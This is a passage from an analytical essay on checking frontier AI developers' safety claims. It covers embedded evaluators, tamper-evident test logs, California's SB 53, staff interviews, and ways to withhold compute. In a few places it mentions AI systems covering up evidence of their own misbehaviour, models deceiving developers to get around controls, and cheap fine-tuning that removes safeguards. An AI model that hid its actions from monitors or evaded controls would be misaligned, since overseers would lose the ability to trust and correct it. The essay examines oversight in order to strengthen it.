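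Narrowing the question is harder to spot, because every answer can still be true. The same report's argument concerned models automating research, and METR thought it missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

Managers can overrule a finding or soften it before publication. In August 2026, Anthropic's public report put the effect of AI on the company's own research at "not yet" a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, which gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic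 risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This does not show that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, but someone who had only the public report could not have known how close the estimate was to two.

### Why compute accounts miss it

Suppose a red team holds 10,000 conversations of 5,000 tokens each with a model that uses 400 billion parameters on each token. At two operations per parameter, the conversations take:

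2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (10,000 × 5,000) = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses 2.5 million times as much compute as the whole red-teaming exercise, which would take about 28 H100-hours at 40% utilisation. Chips often run less efficiently when they generate text, but at a tenth of that efficiency the exercise would still take only 280 H100-hours.

An auditor could not tell from a company's compute accounts whether it had held ten thousand red-teaming conversations or none. A fleet of 100,000 H100s provides 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Dean and Larsen expect a 6% error even with strong auditing, which comes to 4.3 million chip-hours, enough for 150,000 exercises of that size.

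Tests of AI agents use more compute, because an agent may work for hours on one task. If a company gives its model 1,000 tasks, lets it try each one ten times and processes a million tokens per attempt, the total is about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is 200 times as much as the conversations, but only about 0.008% of the fleet's monthly compute. Very long inputs add somewhat more than this formula allows for.

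Requiring a minimum amount of compute for red-teaming would not ensure that the red-teaming is honest, because ten thousand conversations about recipes can take as many operations as ten thousand attempts to make the model sabotage its owner's code.

### What a tamper-evident log can add

Records of individual tests are more useful than totals. Before each test, software on the developer's servers can log the time and the hashes of the model and the test. Each entry also includes a hash of the previous entry, so changing or deleting an old entry would change every later hash. The developer sends the newest hash to a regulator every day. If the regulator later asks for the log, it can compare the log with those hashes to check that the developer has not rewritten it.

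Suppose the log lists 40 tests of a model, but the safety report covers only 36. The regulator can ask what happened to the other four. This protects well against selective reporting, and the regulator doesn't need to see any results until it finds a gap.

A log cannot show a test that nobody ran, or one that the company ran outside the logging system. A 400-billion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter fits on a single eight-chip server, so a manager could run an unrecorded test with little hardware. The model under test may also be able to interfere with the record. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and recommended protecting the tools that record their actions as critical security systems.

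The company may also have good reasons for leaving out the four tests. Perhaps two had faulty code and two duplicated others. To find out, somebody has to read the results and question the people who ran the tests.

### Outside reviewers and embedded evaluators

The lightest form of outside review relies on the company's own documents. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but did neither. A reviewer who sees only the company's report can find a weak argument or a miscounted survey, but not an experiment that the report omits.

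Embedded evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that every leading AI company accept them, and called this the key step in making it possible to verify promises to slow down. The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work on these terms.

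According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), the team has six members, with company laptops, office space and about the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in a few categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

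An assessment that METR began before those terms shows how much redaction can matter. Between August and October 2026, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before late 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

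Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, and the problem is difficult because the evidence that would best support a safety finding can also be a trade secret.

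OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In November 2026 it signed agreements with METR and three other organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that their access falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Apollo will have six people at the company for four months. They will examine four claims:

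- Training did not reward the model for working against its developers.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out such behaviour.
- The model has not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The restriction on employees' accounts protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also means that an employee who describes a suppressed test has to point Apollo to a document or log entry before readers can learn what the test found.

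### Who pays the evaluators, and what they can do

In September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as another embedded evaluator. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluation, although Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding, which does not yet exist. Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the company it evaluates. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

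METR is funded by donations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. It raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026. A company unhappy with METR cannot cut its budget, but may be able to end the access its work depends on. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke.

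In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that embedded evaluators can stay independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them to and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also argues that evaluators who sit beside people earning several times their salary will eventually apply for the same jobs. Karpf sees a closer parallel in Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

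METR's published work is some evidence against the comparison with Enron. METR rejected the reasoning in one Anthropic report and, in another, questioned whether the company had crossed its own threshold. Karpf's point about enforcement is stronger, because METR's objections embarrassed Anthropic at most, and no evaluator in the table below can stop a company from training or releasing a model.

| Checker | Who chooses and pays | Access | If it objects |
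|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic chooses; donors pay | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | It publishes, with redactions in preset categories |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic chooses and pays | Comparable to an employee's | No reporting standard yet |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI chooses | Selected models, data and staff for four months | It publishes two reports, with limits on what staff told it |
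| Auditor under the White House accord | Each company hires its own | No common standard | It reports to a committee of the company's board |
| Whistleblower under California's SB 53 | Nobody; an employee decides to speak | Whatever the employee already knows | The attorney general can investigate and sue |

### The White House accord and Amodei's outline for a law

Outside auditing became a general commitment on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed an accord on advanced AI. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the accord's four layers of control: each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent auditor also checks this, and an independent board committee receives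 everyone's reports.

The accord is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as telling companies to press ahead and police themselves. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump also considered creating a ten-person board to oversee AI safety but did not say who would sit on it.

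In December the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to a timetable. By 31 December 2026, each is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to convene its board committee. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

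The timing is also awkward, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards to audit, and it then writes those standards itself. The underlying difficulty, according to Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that AI companies rarely make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, whereas financial auditors can compare a company's accounts with detailed common rules. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish more of their evidence about risk, so that outside researchers can work out what good standards would be. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports similar doubts about the state of the science.

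A law could provide the legal force that the accord lacks. In November 2026 Amodei outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve its successors (the wait of 60 to 90 days), and broader measures to pace development. The first three would require all leading developers to do much of what Anthropic now does voluntarily.

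Critics distrust the plan partly for that reason. Karpf complained in September that Amodei favours rules that suit Anthropic and require competitors to copy what it already does. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November version "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The two have very different aims, since Karpf wants tougher government enforcement. A legislature could meet much of Karpf's objection by letting a public body choose the evaluators and paying them from a levy on all large developers. Anthropic could still benefit from having started early, but it could not pick or dismiss its own evaluators.

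### California's reporting, whistleblower and penalty rules

California's SB 53 already makes some dishonest reporting illegal. Its heaviest duties apply to developers that are above its compute threshold and have annual revenue of more than $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must summarise their assessment of catastrophic risk and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

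Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless the deception occurs during a test designed to bring it out. The state will therefore often learn of alarming red-team results only through the developer's summary of its risk assessment, where selective reporting is easiest.

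The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic expects to invest $1 billion in evaluation over five years, an average of more than $1 million every two days, so the fine alone is unlikely to deter a large company. Bad publicity and investor lawsuits may worry such a company more, especially if it is preparing to go public, as Anthropic is.

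Liability works best against plain falsehoods. If a company reports that a model passed a test it failed, a log entry and the original result could prove the violation. It would be much harder to prosecute a company for writing "not yet by a factor of two" when its central estimate was just below two. Liability also depends on somebody discovering the falsehood, so the law's protection of whistleblowers matters.

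SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, which should include most red-teamers. Developers may not punish them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and inform their directors of the reports every quarter. A data-centre engineer who notices missing logs is not employed to assess or manage these risks, so they would have to rely on California's more general whistleblower law.

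The wider success of SB 53 depends on how California carries it out. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study by a large group for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies the power to verify their claims. The study advises California to build its capacity for outside evaluation and ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also lists remaining practical choices, such as how detailed the safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. These choices matter beyond California because New York and Illinois have adopted similar legal frameworks.

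Few people could do this work. By the time the study appeared, one of its writers had moved to the Office of Emergency Services, another had moved to Anthropic, and one of its advisers had joined OpenAI. Such moves bring needed expertise into government, but they also support Karpf's worry about a revolving door.

### Interviewing staff

Interviews by a regulator put less pressure on any one employee than whistleblowing, which depends on someone taking a personal risk. The regulator picks employees at random, interviews them away from the company and asks everyone the same questions, such as whether they know of a safety test that the company stopped or left out of a report. If enough people take part, managers cannot easily tell who revealed something.

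Random interviews are much more likely to uncover a suppressed result when more people know about it. Suppose a company has 400 research staff, 20 of them know about a suppressed result, and 10 of those would admit it in an interview. Forty random interviews would have a 66% chance of reaching at least one of those 10. If only four people knew and two would admit it, the chance would fall to 19%. Because a red team can be very small, the regulator should interview all its members and select randomly from everyone else.

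Employees who answer truthfully can still mislead an interviewer. METR informally polled Anthropic employees on how much faster the company's best internal model made them at their own work, and their average estimate was about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence and estimated the company's overall speed-up at about two times. Interviewers will do better with questions that have checkable answers, such as who ran a test, when, and where the results are.

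### Do these instruments need compute oversight?

Supporters of compute oversight can argue that evaluators and auditors see only what the company shows them. A team with employee access might examine every test of one model and never hear of a more capable model on another cluster. The team would have to account for all the company's chips to conclude that nothing was hidden.

This is right about large hidden projects. METR's first assessment at OpenAI, for example, will cover what OpenAI describes as its largest reinforcement learning run so far. A verified register of training runs would confirm that description and show whether a similar run had happened elsewhere. Apollo needs reasonably complete records of internal use to support its claim that models have not worked against OpenAI during that use. If network taps showed that a model had produced 10 trillion tokens inside the company,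 but the transcripts given to Apollo contained only 9.7 trillion, Apollo would know that 3% was missing.

The case for compute oversight fails for small things, including most suppressed red-team results. No compute audit will find 28 missing chip-hours, so a regulator has to learn about those results from people or test logs. In a company that allows real access, an embedded evaluator can discover even a large secret project without chip records, by reading invoices and talking to the people who buy the chips, pay for the electricity and maintain the machines. The case is much stronger between rival states, where employees may be too frightened or too loyal to talk.

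Compute oversight also needs human checkers, because chip records seldom show what a job was for. When an auditor finds a research job labelled as safety work, asking the person who started the job may be the quickest way to test the label. Interviews can also reveal work that a company has moved to a supplier's chips, which the company's own logs would miss. A simple count of training compute depends less on human checkers, but a whistleblower may still be the only person who can tell a regulator about an unlisted cluster.

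A domestic regulator with a limited budget would probably do best to start with evaluators, protected interviews and test logs. These methods work with existing chips, and evaluators can ask about compute from their first day. Chip-level checks become worth their much higher cost when the regulator has to rule out a large secret project and cannot count on an insider to reveal it.

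## Withholding compute as a sanction

Detecting a breach and stopping it are separate steps, and different organisations often carry them out. An evaluator who discovers a secret project can report it, but the project will continue until somebody with power over the company, its chips or its electricity stops it. A regulator may learn of an illegal training run but have no legal power to halt it. The US government can block chip shipments to a company without knowing anything about its safety practices.

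### From an odd reading to a full cut-off

Suppose a law forbids training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP without approval. A developer rents 100,000 H100s from a cloud provider and reports that 7% of them were idle last month. Power readings suggest that half of the chips reported as idle were busy. If these 3,500 chips are training a model at 40% utilisation, the run will cross the limit after about 83 days. Thirty of those days have already passed, so the regulator has a little over seven weeks to respond.

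1. **Clarification.** The regulator gives the developer a week to explain. New servers often run test programs before they enter service, and meters can be faulty, so an explanation that matches the logs would close the case.
2. **Closer inspection.** The developer blames hardware tests, but its logs show none. Inspectors spend two weeks on site, interview engineers and find saved copies of an unregistered model, which has used about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The run is still below the limit, but the developer has lied about it.
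3. **Partial cut-off.** The cloud provider suspends the 3,500 chips and refuses the developer any new ones. The other 96,500 continue to serve customers.
4. **Full cut-off.** The developer resumes the run on other chips, and the provider suspends the whole account. The regulator says what the developer must do to get it back, such as hand over the model and open its records.

After the partial cut-off, the developer could still finish the run in little more than a day by diverting all its remaining chips. To prevent this, the provider would have to check those chips daily or reduce the account much further. An immediate full cut-off would be safer in this case but unfair in most others. If nine in ten unusual readings have innocent causes, an automatic cut-off would punish nine honest developers for every cheat.

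*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) suggests that cloud providers respond to violations with actions fixed in advance, such as informing the regulator or limiting the customer's access. Fixing them in advance makes it harder for a developer to use up the seven weeks arguing about procedure.

### Four ways to cut off compute

Cloud suspension is one of four main ways to withhold compute. The last column gives Ansari's ratings of how ready the technology is.

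| Measure | Who acts | Legal basis today | How fast it works | Who else it harms | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend a cloud customer | The cloud provider | Its contract; US export rules for some foreign customers | Minutes after the decision | The customer's own users | Deployable now |
| Refuse or revoke an export licence | The exporting country's government | Export control law | At once for new chips; no direct effect on installed ones | Chip makers and the buyer's customers | Deployable now |
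| Let a chip's digital licence expire | Whoever signs the licences | None specific to AI chips | Hours to weeks, depending on the licence | Everyone who uses the chips | Requires R&D; politically speculative |
| Order a site to power down | A court or government, through the operator or electricity supplier | General court and emergency powers | Minutes to hours after the order | Every customer in the building | Not rated |

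### Suspending a cloud customer

Cloud providers already suspend accounts, restrict customers' use of AI chips and refuse to host particular software. Heim and colleagues compare these providers to airlines, which must check passengers' identities, keep records and deny boarding in certain cases. They propose that providers refuse compute to developers who lack a required licence, and shut down an AI system that is spreading out of control like a computer worm. They consider this more precise than export controls, because a provider can act against one customer or even one computing job.

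A suspended developer can try to rent chips elsewhere, perhaps through a subsidiary. Providers therefore need to know who owns and runs each customer and what it wants the chips for, much as banks vet their customers. A provider can easily do these checks alone, but providers would have to share the results to stop a suspended customer from moving to a competitor. President Biden's 2023 executive order required American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to domestic customers who use enough compute to train frontier models.

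Since 19 November 2026, US export rules have directly covered some cloud customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that the new rule is meant to stop foreign companies from renting, in third countries, chips they are not allowed to buy. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

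The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s. At 40% utilisation, these chips would take just over a year to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. Chips in linked data centres are counted together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting one customer's chips between them.

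Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The threat of losing access to new chips is a sanction against the cloud provider and gives it a reason to drop the customer. But 90 days is longer than the 83-day run in the example. A regulator that wants to interrupt a run needs the power to order a suspension within days.

### Refusing an export licence

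Export control has the firmest legal basis of the four measures, and the United States uses it regularly. The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts many buyers with US headquarters. It formally removed most of the 2025 diffusion rule. Licences can carry conditions on physical security, but the November restrictions depend mainly on where a customer is based and who owns it, so a company that neglected every safety test could still qualify.

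Refusing a licence does little to stop a breach already under way. A developer with 100,000 H100s installed can perform 10²⁵ FLOP in less than three days at 40% utilisation, even if it can't buy more. The refusal hurts more over time. If competitors double their compute every six months and the developer gets no new chips, after a year it will have a quarter of the compute it would otherwise have had.

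The threat to withhold chips also works only if developers who comply can keep buying them. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the AI Overwatch Act, a bill that would bar sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Nvidia has already stopped selling its licensed H200 chips there. A ban may slow Chinese developers, but it gives them no reason to accept safety inspections, because they would not get the chips either way. To use exports as leverage in a safety agreement, the United States would have to offer to sell China some chips.

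### Chips that need a renewable licence

A digital licence would extend control to chips that have already left the factory. The most detailed design that Ansari reviews, by James Petrie, puts thousands of small security circuits on each chip. It would work roughly like this:

1. The chip generates a random number and sends it to the licensing authority.
2. If the owner is in good standing, the authority signs a message that contains this number and an allowance of computing.
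3. The security circuits check the signature with a key built into the chip. An old licence fails because it contains a different random number.
4. Each circuit reduces the allowance as the chip works.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuits block the parts of the chip they guard, and it stops working properly.

With 10,000 circuits of 40,000 transistors each, the system would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of an H100's total. An attacker would have to defeat the circuits on every chip separately. RAND has described a milder version in which a chip without a valid licence falls to 1% of its normal performance. At that speed, 100,000 H100s would need more than nine months for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, instead of three days.

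How quickly the sanction works depends on how much use each licence allows. Suppose each licence covers a week of normal use, and the chips renew on different days. When the authority stops signing licences, the average chip has three and a half days left, and the whole fleet could still perform 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Daily licences would cut that to 1.7 × 10²⁴, but a day-long fault at the authority would then also stop every honest owner's chips.

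Ansari rates both off-switches and remote disablement as requiring R&D. By April 2026, nobody had manufactured Petrie's design or tested it against physical attack, and new hardware takes years to replace old. According to Ansari, companies trying to defeat these controls would mostly look for software flaws, which existing protections can largely address. Better-equipped groups could disturb a chip's voltage to make it accept a false licence. A state laboratory could cut into a chip and rewire it, but doing this to thousands of chips would be impractical. A state would do better to plant a flaw at the design stage or in the factory, which would affect every chip made there.

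Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that US Representative Bill Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced AI chips. A chip could not connect until its licence was verified.

### Ordering a site to power down

Turning off a data centre needs no new technology, and compliance is easy to check. A site with 100,000 H100s draws more than 125 megawatts, so the electricity supplier would immediately see whether it had shut down. Inspectors would also have to check for generators on site, which could keep it running without the supplier.

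Governments and courts can sometimes order a business to stop, and grid operators can disconnect customers in an emergency, but nobody designed these powers for breaches of AI safety rules. A company would probably go to court to challenge an order to stop or disconnect it. An AI law could specify who may issue such an order, on what evidence, and how quickly a judge must review it.

Powering down a data centre stops the computing but leaves the weights on the drives, so the developer can later resume training from the last saved copy. An hour's notice would let other customers save their work, but it would also give the developer time to copy a large model elsewhere over an ordinary data-centre link. Inspectors should therefore restrict outgoing connections before anyone announces the shutdown. In a shared building, cutting off one customer's servers will usually do less damage than cutting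 power to the whole building.

### Knowing where the chips are

None of these measures works on chips that nobody can find. A provider cannot suspend a customer who has bought smuggled chips, and a licensing authority needs to know which chips belong to the developer it wants to punish.

The chip registry that inspectors need for random sampling would also help enforce this sanction, provided that owners reported every resale and lease. Until a registry exists, governments can search customs data for unusual routes through third countries.

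Location checks could confirm the registry's entries. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply, and the server times it. Signals can travel at most 300 kilometres per millisecond, the speed of light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. If a chip registered in Singapore were actually in Shanghai, it could not pass this test with a server in Singapore, because the round trip would take at least 25 milliseconds. A slow reply does not prove that the chip is far away, because ordinary network delays can also cause one.

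Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. The software version is a near-term option, while a version built securely into the hardware still needs R&D. Some researchers would also disable any chip whose location cannot be confirmed, so a network fault that prevented confirmation would shut down the chip.

The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking. As drafted, it would allow inspections of facilities, statements from companies, or signals that a chip sends when it comes online. These options differ greatly in strength. A smuggler can easily sign a false statement, but faking a chip's location is much harder because the signal's travel time limits how far away the chip can be. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested,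 and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements, though they put nothing in writing.

Nvidia has since decided to do part of this on its own. Faisal reports that the company will require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits.

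As of 5 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was not yet law. Congressional leaders had agreed to add it to the annual defence bill along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking machines. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a report that this was the first time Scott had signalled support for the bills.

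On the same day, Scott's committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggling. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," Huang said (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) describes the case, drawing partly on the New York Times. In late 2023 the United States blocked sales of AI chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks later, a newly created Singapore company took over Megaspeed, and four days after that Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. Megaspeed ended the year with $5.7 million in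 cash but went on to buy billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Its main customer was the Chinese company Alibaba. Suppliers needed no licence to sell to Megaspeed because it was formally a Singaporean company.

Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but the company continued to receive chips from Nvidia's other customers. A supplier's blacklist isn't enough to cut off a company if other buyers can resell freely. A registry that recorded resales would have revealed the deliveries, and a serious identity check might have prompted questions about how such a small company could afford the chips.

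McGuire complains that Huang could not or would not tell senators at the hearing how many chips Megaspeed received, and nobody has established how many ended up in China. The number matters a great deal for enforcement because, if a chip and its share of a server cost $40,000, each billion dollars buys 25,000 chips, enough to perform 10²⁵ FLOP in under 12 days. Ansari quotes an earlier assessment that diversion was "relatively small and insignificant", which now needs re-examining.

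Location checks can verify where a chip is, but not who is using it. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) reproduces an opening statement in which Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Those chips would pass a location check because they are where their owners say they are. A sanction against a developer therefore needs cloud identity checks as well as location checks.

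### Where the threat is weak

Cloud suspension works best against a developer that rents chips from an independent company. Some of the largest developers, including Google and Meta, run their own data centres, and others have close partnerships with a cloud provider. Heim and colleagues argue that a company should not escape the rules by calling its computing internal. The law can place the same duties on such a company as on an independent provider, but Google's cloud division would still have to suspend Google's own researchers. Outside inspectors would have to confirm that it had done so, and the government would need the power to shut down the data centre if it refused. A cloud provider may also hesitate to cut off a partner that accounts for a large share of its business.

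A state that makes its own chips can resist this sanction more effectively, because it can ignore foreign licences and order its domestic cloud companies to keep serving a sanctioned developer. Experts disagree about how close China is to this position. Ansari cites one assessment that parts of China's chip industry are generations behind, and another that some of its chips are approaching recent Western designs.

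Using the sanction may also weaken it. Ansari describes a game-theoretic study in which very strict export controls led the rival to develop its own technology faster. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that China's government objected strongly in July 2026 when Congress moved to put the three chip measures into the defence bill. The MATCH Act is partly meant to preserve American leverage by limiting China's access to chipmaking machines. Ansari estimates that the concentration of chip manufacturing could erode between about 2032 and 2036. Off-switches may take six to eight years to develop and spread, so they could arrive just as other countries become able to make chips without them.

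Withholding compute cannot undo harm that has already happened. If a developer has published a dangerous model's weights, or a thief has copied them, suspending the developer's account does not delete those copies or stop people from using them, though it can still deter other developers.

Withholding compute is usually too blunt a sanction for small breaches. A one-day suspension of 100,000 H100s, at $2 per chip-hour, would take away $4.8 million worth of compute, nearly five times the maximum fine for a violation of California's SB 53. It would also interrupt service to hospitals, banks and others who had done nothing wrong. A fine fits a late report better because the company pays it and its users keep their service. If even larger fines failed, a regulator could freeze the developer's purchases of new chips or suspend some of its research computing before cutting off the chips that serve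 customers.

### Who holds the switch

A system that can cut off a dangerous developer's compute can also be used against a political opponent, a business rival or another country's economy. Ansari lists dangers including oppressive governments that misuse chip registries, large AI companies that shape the rules to exclude competitors, and the suppression of academic and open-source research. A hacker who stole the authority's signing key might be able to cause similar damage.

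Other countries have particular reason to worry about remote disablement because the United States currently dominates chip design. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect a nuclear plant but cannot switch it off from abroad. Ansari therefore considers the objection to remote disablement mainly political, and rates the political feasibility of such a mechanism as speculative even if the engineering succeeds.

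Supporters reply that no single party should control whether chips can run. Petrie and colleagues propose that operating licences should need approval from all, or a majority, of a defined group of governments. With a suitable signature scheme, chips could reject any licence that lacks enough of these governments' signatures.

Suppose five governments share control of compute, and three must agree to cut off a developer. If each has a 10% chance of supporting an abusive cut-off, and they decide independently, it has about a 0.9% chance of going ahead. If each has an 80% chance of supporting a justified cut-off, it has a 94% chance. Requiring all five to agree would almost eliminate abuse, but only 33% of justified cut-offs would go ahead. However, governments rarely decide independently. If three of the five are close allies, the chance of an abusive cut-off could be much higher than 0.9%.

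With expiring licences, it also matters whether the governments have to approve renewing a licence or withholding it. If all five must sign each renewal, any one of them can shut down the chips by refusing. If all five must agree to withhold a renewal, any one of them can protect a developer from punishment. Requiring three of the five signatures for a renewal avoids both problems, because any three governments can stop the chips but one or two can't.

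Ansari rates this kind of shared control as speculative. No prototype exists, and nobody has settled who would sign, how they would protect their keys, or what should happen when one of them fails to answer. A country acting alone could introduce simpler protections much sooner. It could require a judge's approval for any cut-off longer than a few days, publish the reasons, and restore the compute automatically unless the regulator renewed its case.

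## What stays unenforced when every compute check works

Suppose inspectors know about every large cluster in the participating countries, developers report truthfully, and governments can cut off compute for anyone who breaks the rules. Baker and colleagues designed their checks for activity that occupies thousands of high-end chips for months, so even perfect checks would miss anything that needs much less. The checks would also miss what happens in countries that refuse inspection, and decisions that involve no computing.

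### Work too small to register

Fine-tuning is the most obvious gap. According to Ansari, it usually takes less than 1% of the compute used for the original training, and it can take far less. Training the 405-billion-parameter Llama model on another 100 million tokens would take about 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 170 H100-hours at 40% utilisation. A group with 64 H100s could finish in under three hours. Kutasov and colleagues changed a model's behaviour substantially with 3 million tokens, so 100 million should be plenty to remove a model's safeguards. European and Californian law count fine-tuning towards a model's compute total, but no inspector would notice a job this small.

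A specialised model may never come near a general compute threshold. Shavit gives the example of computer-vision models that could guide terrorists' drones. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) gives a biological example, xTrimoPGLM, which was trained with about 6 × 10²³ operations. That is about six times the level at which President Biden's order required reports on biological models, but only 6% of the EU's general threshold. 1,000 H100s could train it in 17 days.

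Separate thresholds for risky fields are easy to avoid. Biden's order applied its lower threshold only to models trained mainly on biological data, so a developer could have avoided it by keeping that data just under half of the total. The lower threshold may also have covered the wrong models, since Hooker saw no clear sign that models above it were more dangerous than their predecessors.

A modest model can also become more capable in use by reasoning longer or by producing many answers and keeping the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model below a training compute threshold could match models above it this way. This has limits, though. A GPT-4-level model, for example, might gain little from 100,000 times its normal inference compute.

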